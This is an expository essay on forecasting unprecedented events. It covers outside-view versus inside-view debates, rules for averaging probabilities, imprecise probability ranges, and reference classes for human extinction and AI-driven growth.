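Kokotajlo's list for the inside view is as mixed as his list for the outside view, with detailed models, rough models, expertise, vivid imagining and trust in a few chosen people. Cotra's model appears on both lists because people call it an inside view when they compare it with a simple growth trend and an outside view when they compare it with one insider's opinion. Kokotajlo's impression is that only about a fifth of the people who use the term "outside view" have a comparison class in mind.

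Correcting for a bias is an example of what worries Kokotajlo. Suppose a forecaster thinks her colleagues are too excited about AI, so she adds ten years to her forecast and calls this the outside view. She chose the ten years by intuition, and she may not have looked for biases in the other direction. Kahneman and Tversky's method earned its reputation by using data from the comparison class to set the size of the correction. Kokotajlo likes most of the practices on his lists, but he wants people to name the one they are using. A forecaster who says she is using a comparison class will soon have to explain which one she chose and why.

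The post drew a negative review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer had found the distinction very useful and thought many of the listed uses were legitimate. The reviewer argued that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes dropping those. Tabooing a word originally meant setting it aside briefly to work out what one meant by it, and the reviewer remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" making conversations worse. The reviewer's milder advice was to be more specific and to ask others to do the same. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but still preferred his own version, and suggested polling the community on whether the ban had helped.

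A second reviewer offered a better defence of the old terms. The practices on the outside list are ways of finding patterns, and those on the inside list are ways of finding mechanisms. The reviewer thought it useful to keep track of which kind of argument someone is making, even if neither kind is better in general. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* contains an example. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating computing trends, expected cheap computers to match the brain in the 2020s and then keep improving at the same rate for decades. Yudkowsky asked about the mechanism behind that pattern, which was human research. He wanted to know why machines that thought thousands of times faster than people would not speed up chip design. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was exactly what would keep the trend going.

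Pattern-based arguments can also be useful without a formal class. One commenter had heard people argue that AI had just reached insect-level intelligence, at about the time computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match ours. He noticed that Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had placed the same milestone decades earlier, and concluded that people easily see insect-level intelligence in whatever machines they have. Another reader replied that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip and so wouldn't count, and the first commenter conceded that this was possible. Even with only three past claims, someone had to read each one closely and judge what its author meant.

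The two terms describe a real difference, and the reviewers are right to keep it. But that difference does not make evidence for one practice apply to another. For example, Flyvbjerg's construction data are not evidence for or against distrusting claims that sound like science fiction.

### Averaging 60% and 1%

Most forecasters use both kinds of argument, so they have to decide what to do when the two conflict. Kokotajlo describes a common procedure in which people consult some outside-view methods, add inside-view methods if they feel expert enough, and combine the answers using weights that feel right. He argues that neither Tetlock's advice nor the tournament results support this procedure.

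Suppose a causal model gives an unprecedented event a 60% chance of happening within 20 years, and the nearest comparison class gives 1%. The plain average is 30.5%. Another rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 60:40, or 1.5, for the model and 1:99, or 0.0101, for the class, so the combined odds are

√(1.5 × 0.0101) = 0.123,

which is a probability of 0.123/1.123, or 11%. The two rules use the same inputs and give them equal weight, yet one answer is nearly three times the other.

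The plain average is correct if the forecaster believes that exactly one of the two methods is right and that each is equally likely to be. Her overall probability is then halfway between 60% and 1%, or 30.5%. The geometric mean of the odds suits a different case, in which both figures are noisy readings of the same evidence and the errors are as likely to multiply the odds by some factor as to divide them by it. Because it averages the logarithms of the odds, it cancels some of the noise.

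The plain average and the geometric mean also treat small probabilities differently. If the base rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, the plain average would fall only from 30.5% to 30.0%, while the geometric mean would fall from 11% to 1.2%. If the base rate were zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the model's figure. This is a serious drawback for unprecedented events, because their past frequency is zero and any other base rate depends on the choice of reference class or prior.

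On the other hand, the geometric mean handles new evidence better. Suppose the forecaster learns something that is twice as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. That raises the model's figure to 75% and the class's to about 2%, and their plain average is 38.5%. If she had averaged first and then updated, she would have got 46.7%. That is the correct answer if she believes that one of the methods is right, because the model gave the evidence a higher probability, so the evidence should also increase her trust in the model. Averaging the updated figures with fixed weights leaves out that increase. The geometric mean gives 19.8% whether she updates first or averages first.

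Tetlock's advice to start from the base rate and then adjust suggests a third approach, in which the forecaster treats the base rate as a prior and the model as evidence. Moving from 1% to 60% requires a likelihood ratio of about 150, which means she must think she was 150 times as likely to meet such a persuasive model if the event was coming as if it was not. The plain average corresponds to a ratio of about 43 and the geometric mean to about 12. Even 12 may be too high, because persuasive models of things that never happen are fairly common, but the forecaster now has a specific claim to argue about. She should also check whether the modeller's 60% already allows for the base rate, to avoid counting it twice.

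### Where the weights come from

Weighting the model and the reference class equally is a choice, and the result depends heavily on it. If the model has weight w, the geometric rule multiplies the model's odds raised to the power w by the reference class's odds raised to the power 1 − w.

| Weight on the model | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 25% | 16% | 3% |
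| 50% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 75% | 45% | 30% |
| 90% | 54% | 48% |

When both methods have a track record, the forecaster can calculate how much weight to give each. If their errors are unrelated and average zero, each method's weight should be inversely proportional to its average squared error. A weather service can do this with two computer models after a few months of forecasts. For the first space elevator, or the first machine far beyond human ability, neither method has a record on similar questions, so the forecaster sets the weights using the untrained intuition that the methods were supposed to replace, although she can now move the answer only between 1% and 60%.

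In the discussion under his post, Kokotajlo added that dividing the methods into inside and outside views before weighting them has no more evidence behind it than any other division. He still guessed that a weighted mixture beats plain intuition, because it forces people to consider more arguments before they judge. He ranked Tetlock's full procedure above the mixture. In that procedure, the forecaster breaks the question into parts, finds base rates for the parts, adjusts them cautiously, seeks other perspectives and only then combines the results. A reader who had used the simple mixture for his own AI forecast remained unconvinced. He thought that dividing the methods helps a non-expert give most of the weight to base rates.

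Averaging also has a mathematical justification, which holds even if nobody knows how good the methods are. On the original Brier scale, where lower is better, the model's 60% scores 0.32 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. The reference class's 1% scores 1.96 if the event happens and 0.0002 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One method, chosen by coin toss (expected score) | 1.14 | 0.36 |
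| Plain average, 30.5% | 0.97 | 0.19 |

The average beats the coin toss by 0.17 either way. Averaging always beats picking at random when the forecasts differ, because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately. The geometric mean has a similar guarantee under a different scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster who has no idea which method is better should therefore average them. Averaging is not guaranteed to beat the better method, so someone with good grounds for preferring the model, as Szilard had once uranium was known to split, would lose accuracy by mixing in the base rate.

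In Cotra's forecast, averaging offset errors in opposite directions but could not correct one that all the anchors shared. The anchors differed enormously, but Astral Codex Ten found that the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, leaving the average close to the most plausible one. The blog left open whether this was luck or a sign that the method worked. But every anchor relied on the same estimate of algorithmic progress, which was too low, so no change in their weights could have corrected that error.

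## The case for ranges of probability instead of single numbers

When a causal model and a base rate give different probabilities, a forecaster who averages them has to choose the averaging rule and the weights largely by intuition. Supporters of imprecise probability would give a range instead, because they think that when there is little evidence, neither intuition nor a formal rule justifies choosing one number over others close to it.

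A forecaster who gives a range of probabilities keeps several probability distributions without choosing between them. This differs from giving a range of values for an unknown quantity. Davidson's disputed range for the limits of AI software, for example, covers possible sizes of an improvement, and a single distribution could assign probabilities to those sizes.

Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) rejects ranges of probability but gives good examples of why people favor them. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, the chance of heads next time is clearly about 83%. Hardly anyone has evidence on whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly right. Now suppose a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste from a bag. We have no statistics on such people and no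 symmetry that would let us apply the principle of indifference. Asked for the chance that the next item is toothpaste, many philosophers would say something like "10% to 80%". One of them, James Joyce, thinks the evidence itself is vague, so even unlimited brainpower would not justify a more exact answer.

### Norton on equal probabilities

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that equal probabilities do not express ignorance. He takes an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain and we know nothing else about him. If we treat the three countries as equally likely, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3. It becomes 1/2 if we group Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles and treat the two remaining options as equally likely.

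Philosophers usually blame the principle of indifference for such contradictions, as van Fraassen did with his cube factory, but Norton blames the assumption that a state of belief must be a probability. He imagines waiting for a coded message about land and sea, then learning that the sender is using a second code book, in which every message means the opposite. Someone completely ignorant would see no reason to change her beliefs, so she must believe any claim as strongly as its negation. If those beliefs were probabilities, each would be 50%. But then the probabilities of "land and sea", "land only", "sea only" and "neither" would add up to 200%.

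Norton also criticises Jaynes's argument from units of measurement. If one person times a process in minutes and another times it in seconds, both know that the second person's numbers will be 60 times larger, so their problems are not quite identical. Norton therefore considers only relabellings that leave a problem looking exactly the same. The more ignorant someone is, the more of these relabellings there are, and her prior has to stay the same under each one. For a quantity known only to lie between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many, including replacing x with 1 − x and replacing x with 1 − √(2x − x²). Norton proves that no probability distribution stays the same under all of them.

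Norton's alternative is to assign a single value, "ignorance", to every claim that is neither certain nor impossible. This is consistent, but Bayes' rule can't update that value, so it is of little use to a forecaster who expects to learn more. Norton also objects to sets of probabilities, because every member still obeys the addition rule, which he thinks doesn't hold for ignorance. His argument against single-number probabilities is good, but supporters of ranges need their own argument for using ranges instead.

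*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) describes the statistician Peter Walley's proof that only one coherent model of belief meets two natural requirements for ignorance. The requirements are that neither the names of the possibilities nor the way we divide them up should matter. The model gives every uncertain event the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. If the possibilities are France and two other countries, France gets the same range whether or not we group the other two together.

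### DiGiovanni on best guesses

Most people asked for a forecast have at least a hunch, but in 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that a hunch seldom justifies a precise number. A forecaster's choice of 12% rather than 9% or 17% is arbitrary unless she has a reason for it. Her intuition could be a reason, but it is only as reliable as the process that produced it. For forecasts about human-level AI and beyond, feedback is sparse and the subject is unusually complex, so DiGiovanni sees no reason to think anyone's intuition is accurate to within a few percentage points.

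Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trained intuition lead to much the same doubt, but DiGiovanni also concludes that if we discount a hunch, there may be no other number to replace it. He thinks that ranges should widen gradually as questions have less precedent, but he does not claim that we know nothing or that no event is more likely than another.

Critics have replied that people forecast fairly novel events with some success. DiGiovanni answers that this shows, at best, that people can be accurate to some degree of precision in some fields, and that it doesn't establish how precise they can be on much stranger questions. Another critic objected that every belief rests on something nobody can justify, so it is unfair to demand more of probabilities. DiGiovanni agrees that some beliefs are foundational but denies that "12%" is one of them. He adds that having to choose a number is not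 a reason to choose any particular one.

In 2026 a critic replied that people can have good reasons they are unable to state. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. This shows that an unexplained judgement need not be arbitrary. But mathematicians eventually see many conjectures proved or refuted, so they can learn which of their hunches to trust. The example therefore supports trusting trained intuition, but DiGiovanni's doubts concern questions on which nobody has any.

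### How a set of priors learns

The range from 0 to 1 is honest but useless, so Walley looked for a set of priors that starts there and narrows with evidence. He introduced his imprecise Dirichlet model in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996). For an event that either happens or doesn't, each prior in the model works like an imaginary record of s earlier trials, in which the event happened a fraction t of the time. After a successes in n real trials, the chance of success on the next one is

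(a + st)/(n + s).

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both have t = 1/2, with s = 2 for Laplace and s = 1 for Jeffreys. Someone who knows nothing about the event has no reason to set t at 1/2, so Walley fixes s and includes every t between 0 and 1. The forecast becomes a range from a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s).

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) uses Walley's example of a closed bag of marbles. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With the model's parameter s set to 2, the chance that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8. Walley's range is the same whether we classify marbles as red or not red, or as red, blue or green. The usual extension of Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary marble to each category, gives 2/8 under the first classification and 2/9 under the second.

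After n failures and no successes, the range runs from 0 to s/(n + s). With s = 2, the event that has not happened in 70 years has a chance of between 0 and 2/72, or 2.8%, of happening next year. Laplace's 1.4% is in the middle of that range. The table gives the top of the range for several values of s.

| Failures so far | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 50% |
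| 70 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The ranges are wider for longer periods. With s = 2, the chance of ten more years without the event is (70 × 71)/(80 × 81), or 77%, under the least favourable prior, so the chance that it happens within ten years lies between 0 and 23%. With s = 1, the upper bound is 12.5%, which is the figure that Gott's rule gives as a single forecast.

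Bernard thinks that a single prior hides how much evidence a forecast rests on. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success before any trials, and also after 100 successes and 100 failures. Walley's model with s = 2 gives 0 to 100% before any trials and 49.5% to 50.5% after those 200. A defender of single numbers can answer that the difference shows up as soon as more evidence arrives. One further success moves Laplace's forecast from 50% to 67% if there were no earlier trials, but only to 50.2% if there were 200. So the full prior records the amount of evidence, although someone who hears only "50%" can't tell how much there is.

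### Sets that never learn

Fixing s lets the range of probabilities narrow as data arrive, even though a forecaster who knows nothing about t presumably knows nothing about s either. Without a limit on s, some prior in the set will always be strong enough to outweigh the data. After 70 failures, a prior equivalent to 7,000 successes still puts the chance of success at 7,000/7,070, or 99%. After a million failures, a stronger prior would give the same answer. The range therefore stays at 0 to 1 however much data the forecaster collects, even though the forecaster updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule.

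The philosopher Seamus Bradley, in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, gives the same result for the set of all beta distributions, the family that includes Walley's priors for a yes-or-no event. He treats this set separately from a wider one that also includes priors that represent scepticism about learning from the past. Nobody should expect the wider set to learn, but the beta set fails to learn even without the sceptical priors. A useful set must therefore leave out some priors that do learn, and the forecaster has to make that judgement before seeing any evidence.

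*For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2015) describes a less obvious way for a range of probabilities to stay wide despite the evidence. A forecaster with a set of priors watches an endless string of 0s and 1s and must judge whether it follows a repeating pattern. Each prior gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to repeating patterns, but the priors differ in which patterns they favour. If the string is all zeros, every prior eventually makes a repeating pattern more likely than not. But there is no limit to how long this can take, so at every stage some priors still put the chance of a pattern close to zero.

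Weatherson nevertheless supports sets, because single priors have a problem with such strings too. Suppose a forecaster with one prior stays open-minded, meaning that further data could always move her probability of a pattern above or below 50%. The philosopher Gordon Belot proved that she must be certain from the start that her probability will eventually settle on the correct side of 50%. Yet she will fail on nearly all strings, in one standard mathematical sense of "nearly all". Weatherson argues that a forecaster with a well-chosen set can remain open-minded without this overconfidence.

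In Walley's model, the range of probabilities can also fail to narrow when the evidence is second-hand. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) considers forecasters who can observe only something that depends on the outcome, not the outcome itself. Suppose that historians report 70 years without an event, and each yearly report has a 1% chance of being wrong. The most extreme priors in Walley's set are almost certain that the event happens every year. Directly observing one year without an event would refute them, but a fallible report would not, because the set always includes a prior extreme enough to make error the more likely explanation. The top of the range therefore stays at 100%, even after 70 reports. The forecaster can avoid this by excluding values of t very close to 0 and 1, but she must then claim to know a little more about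 the event.

### Deciding with a range

Suppose a town has gone 70 years without a flood above a certain height. A barrier costing £1 million would prevent £10 million of damage if such a flood came within ten years. In expected cost, the barrier is worth building if the chance of such a flood is above 10%. Laplace's rule gives 12.3%, which favours building, but the Jeffreys prior gives 6.4%, which doesn't.

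A cautious rule for ranges rejects an option only if another option is better at every probability in the range. With a range of 0 to 23%, the rule rejects neither building the barrier nor doing nothing, because each is better at some probabilities. It does reject a £3 million barrier that gives the same protection, since the cheaper barrier is always better. So the choice between the cheaper barrier and doing nothing depends on the prior.

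Leaving two options unranked differs from judging them equal. Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, imagines a detective deciding whether Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 blame Smith, who has a criminal record and owned the murder weapon. But Smith has an alibi, Jones left footprints at the scene, and a fairly accurate lie detector points to Jones. The detective has no idea who did it. She then learns that 69 witnesses blamed Smith. If she had considered the two suspects exactly equally likely, the extra witness would have made Smith the likelier suspect, but it seems reasonable for her to remain undecided. A set of probabilities allows this, because every probability of Smith's guilt in the set can rise slightly while some remain below 50%. Similarly, a £10,000 discount on the barrier would not settle the town's decision.

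People who want advice may find ranges unhelpful. DiGiovanni thinks that ranges make no difference to most everyday decisions, because the same option comes out best throughout the range. But he thinks they leave every option unranked when decisions are judged by all their consequences into the far future. The 2026 critic replied that the same reasoning would apply to eating a sandwich, which might also have consequences nobody has thought of, yet we eat sandwiches anyway. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it does not show at what point options stop being comparable.

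Other rules lead to a more definite choice. Under one of them, the town should choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. At the top of the range, doing nothing has an expected cost of £2.3 million, compared with £1 million for the barrier, so the town should build the barrier. But this conclusion depends entirely on the top of the range, which in turn depends on the choice of s.

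### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks no decision rule for ranges is acceptable. He imagines a woman who cares only about money and whose probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. He offers her two bets, one right after the other, and tells her about both in advance.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |

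Bet A is favourable if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of them, because every number is either below 60% or above 40%. But under the cautious rule, someone whose range runs from below 40% to above 60% can refuse each bet in turn. She then gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed her $5.

She could prevent this with a stricter rule, such as betting as if the chance of rain were 45%, the midpoint of her range. But her fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be exactly $45, and Elga sees no point in refusing to name a precise probability only to accept precise betting odds. Another suggestion is that refusing Bet A should narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, which would lead her to accept Bet B, but her choice of bets is not evidence about the weather.

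The most promising reply is that she should treat the bets as a pair. The cautious rule excludes the plan of refusing both, because accepting both is $5 better whatever the probability. She should therefore refuse Bet A only if she plans to accept Bet B. Elga asks why she should follow that plan. When she is offered Bet B, its possible payoffs are the same as if nobody had offered her Bet A, and she cares only about money. Some philosophers answer that people who stick to their plans do better overall. Isaac Levi, an early defender of imprecise probability, accepted that she may refuse both, and Elga admits that he has no further argument against anyone who agrees with Levi.

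Elga's argument, which is about perfectly rational people, shows that applying the cautious rule to one choice at a time can mean missing out on a financial gain. A planner can usually avoid this by reviewing related decisions together, as a ministry choosing among flood defences would do anyway.

### When learning widens a range

Dilation, in which learning something relevant makes a forecast less precise, is harder to explain. In Schoenfield's example, the police toss a fair coin to decide which of two cells Smith goes in and which Jones goes in. The detective does not know how the coin landed. Suppose, for illustration, that her probabilities of Smith's guilt run from 20% to 80%. The probability that the guilty man is in Cell 1 is still exactly 50%, because the coin is fair and the result is the same for every probability in that range.

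A witness now picks out the man in Cell 1. If she is 1.5 times as likely to do this when he is guilty as when he is innocent, the detective's probability that he is guilty rises to 60%. The detective then learns that the man is Smith, so she switches to her range for Smith, which runs from 27% to 86% after adjusting for the witness. She would have got the same range if he had been Jones. So she knew in advance that learning who was in Cell 1 would move her from a definite 60% to near-total indecision.

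This is awkward because people should normally trust their better-informed future selves. If she knows that she will have no settled opinion tomorrow, it is unclear why she should have one today. She might also have a reason to avoid the news, since an even-money bet on Cell 1 looks good at 60% but is merely optional once the range has widened. Schoenfield replies that evidence always supports a precise probability, but that people with limited abilities often ought to have imprecise beliefs. Joyce could not give this reply, because he thinks that the evidence itself is imprecise.

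Another reply treats each probability in the set as an adviser whom the detective might trust. Each adviser moves from 60% to another definite number, so none becomes vaguer. The news only makes their existing disagreement about Smith relevant to Cell 1. This makes dilation less puzzling, but Weatherson does not think the advisers represent the forecaster's own opinion. He compares the set to a parliament, whose views can differ from those of every member, and accepts that this view makes dilation harder to explain.

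### Where the ends come from

If the single estimate of 12% is arbitrary, the range "0 to 23%" seems to contain two arbitrary numbers. The top of the town's range was 23% because s was 2. With s = 1 it would be 12.5%, and with s = 1/2 it would be about 6.5%, which is low enough for the cautious rule to reject the barrier. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) considers faults that can disable several components at once, and finds that in its example, s = 2 lowers estimates much too quickly when no failures have occurred. It uses a range of values for s instead, but an analyst still has to choose the ends of that range.

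Supporters can reply that a range need not have exact ends, and that s at least has a clear meaning. It is the number of straight failures needed to lower the top of the range from 100% to 50%, so two forecasters who disagree about s can argue about whether that should take two failures or ten. An arbitrary end also tends to do less harm than an arbitrary single number. Moving a single number across the town's 10% threshold reverses the advice on whether to build, whereas moving one end of a range across it changes whether the range gives definite advice. This reply is weaker if the town uses the worst-case rule, because lowering the top of the range from 12.5% to 6.5% then reverses the advice too.

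A forecaster who reports ranges is also harder to check. The Brier score needs a single probability, so it can't compare her with someone who said 12%. A scorer could collect all the events to which she gave a range of 10% to 30%, and see whether between 10% and 30% of them happened. But a forecaster who always answered "0 to 100%" would pass that test, so the scorer would have to penalise wide ranges and decide how large the penalty should be.

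## Whether an unprecedented event has a comparison class

Supporters of the four approaches disagree first about whether an unprecedented event has a usable comparison class. Something that has never happened still resembles many things that have. A 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs among 50-year-old men, smokers and marathon runners, and those groups die at different rates. If we narrow the class to people exactly like him, he is its only member. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects every major account of probability, including those that do not define probabilities as frequencies. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for a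 single case.

### Natural extinction

Human extinction has never happened, but it has a good comparison class if we ask only about natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) in effect treat each year of our species' existence as a trial that it survived. This record covers unidentified natural dangers as well as asteroids and volcanoes.

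If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Suppose μ is 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000. Over humanity's roughly 200,000 years, μt comes to 13.8, and e^(−13.8) is about one in a million, so anyone who accepts that rate must also believe that humanity has been extraordinarily lucky. Under a less strict test, the limit is the rate that would have given humanity a 10% chance of lasting this long, which is ln 10/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000.

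| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that gives a 10% chance of survival | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The table shows which rates the record makes implausible. A forecaster would also need a prior to say how probable each rate is. Gott's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 200,000 for the coming year, which is below both limits in the first row.

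One objection is that only survivors can study their past, so if science takes a long time to develop, any species that has it will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore modeled the point at which humans become able to study their past as a second random event, and considered only histories in which it comes before extinction. When this event has a constant yearly chance, the limits hardly change. Even if it typically takes billions of years, the stricter limit rises by a factor of only 1.2 and the looser one by less than 2. For example, suppose that science typically takes a million years to appear and that extinction typically comes after a thousand. The few species that develop science in time must have done so unusually fast, so they will find only about a thousand years of history behind them, whereas humans find 200,000.

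The objection succeeds only if science could not have come early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, we could learn nothing about the danger from a record of that length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing clearly varied.

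They also checked their limits against other classes. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance each year for a single species. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. The only problematic figure was a recent estimate that very large volcanic eruptions occur every 17,000 years, which is close to the strictest limit. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

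These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one such war in a thousand would cause human extinction, his lower figure implies a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. The previous 200,000 years are therefore a suitable comparison class for 1962 in a forecast about asteroids, but not in one about nuclear weapons.

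### Machines as a technology or as a species

The estimated chance that machines more capable than people will wipe out humanity depends on which past technologies we compare them with. People have invented thousands of things, and none has wiped out humanity. If we count 1,000 of them, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/1,002, or 0.1%, that the next one will. But most of those inventions could not have killed everyone under any circumstances. If only ten could have, and we count only those, the rule gives 1/12, or 8%.

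The survivor problem is also more serious here, because the dangerous technologies are recent. The record rules out very little, because if the chance of extinction had been 3% a year since the first nuclear weapon, humanity would still have had about a 9% chance of surviving the roughly 80 years since.

People who expect a disaster often prefer to compare the machines with a more capable species meeting less capable ones. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* counts about 543 vertebrate species that have disappeared since 1900. At the background rate of the past two million years, we would expect about nine of the 29,400 species in the study to go extinct between 1900 and 2050. A forecaster could use either the ratio of losses so far to those expected over the whole period, which is already about 60, or the share of species lost, which is less than 2%.

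She can also narrow the class to our closest relatives. Every other human species is extinct, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our own lineage probably drove some of them out. This smaller class matches the new case better because both sides could plan and make tools, but the match is still poor in one respect, since Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens*. The class also has few members, and we know little about how each of them died out.

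### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson compares advanced AI with past jumps in growth. He measured those jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), using estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that time, output roughly tracked population because people lived close to subsistence. Three modes of exponential growth, each with a fixed doubling time, fitted the series well. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, though he acknowledged that brain size is not directly comparable with output.

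| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 | 144 times |

When Hanson wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years. His model gives a shorter doubling time for industry because it treats the industrial transition as slow and still incomplete.

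Hanson then supposed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as the previous ones did. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The date is less clear. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for 16, as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

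The narrow range of doubling times depends on how Hanson combined the modes. He also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for his preferred model. The four-exponential model splits the industrial era into two stages, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, which adds two much smaller speed-ups to the record. The same reasoning then gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

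Three or four cases establish little. If we treat the logarithms of the speed-ups as draws from a bell curve, the standard formula for one more draw gives a 95% range for the next mode's doubling time of about three and a half days to seven weeks under Hanson's preferred model. Under the other model, the range runs from about three hours to nearly 500 years, so the next mode could be slower than the present one.

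Hanson tested both models on data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold growth. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

The early data are also very poor. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review by Ben Garfinkel, traces one widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's figures for those millennia rest on the same book. For the hunting era he had two population estimates, about ten thousand people and about half a million.

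Even people who accept the data disagree about the pattern. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, one commenter objected that a model with three exponentials fits the figures after 1500 badly despite having many adjustable parameters, and he thought continuous acceleration was simpler. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output that took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with no obvious flat stretches between jumps. But doublings have taken longer since 1975. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether to extrapolate the long acceleration or the recent slowdown. Garfinkel thinks a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

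David Roodman pointed out in the same discussion that his statistical model of continuous acceleration and Hanson's model are both arguably outside views. The economy had become somewhat larger by 1820 than Roodman's model predicted, so he accepts that growth may come in jumps. He added that Hanson could have extrapolated further. If each growth mode is over 100 times faster than the last, the mode after next could arrive within days and double output in seconds, which looks more like a reason to doubt the extrapolation than a forecast.

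Hanson is cautious about his forecast. The summary of a later version of his paper says that the data "weakly suggests" a new mode. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, he writes that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the few we have. He predicts there that the economy would double in a week to a month, but dividing the article's current doubling time of 15 years by his speed-ups of 60 and 250 gives three weeks to three months.

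### How the choice of class decides the answer

Hanson expects human-level machines to cause the next jump, and he doubts that they would exterminate people if they were well integrated into the economy. He argues that wars mostly happen between separate nations and ethnic groups, while short and tall people trade and marry without fearing one another. That argument relies on another comparison class, groups of humans who live together, and someone who compared machines with a rival species would expect a much worse outcome.

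In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, groups the expectation of superhuman AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by taw's count have never come true. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute over which class to use "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he says that if he had to play, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that forecasts of continuity are far too conservative. He adds that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled one class and not the others.

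A forecaster estimating the chance of human extinction can get 0.1% or 8% if her comparison class is technologies, and anything from under 2% to near certainty if it is species. If it is growth modes, she gets a forecast of very fast growth but no direct estimate for extinction. Each calculation is simple, and nearly all the disagreement comes from choosing what to count.

### Tests for a good class

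Forecasters could argue less about which comparison class to use if they agreed on what makes one good. A good class should have many members. The record of natural extinction risk covers 200,000 years, whereas Hanson's class contains three or four jumps. But size alone is not enough, as the thousands of harmless inventions show.

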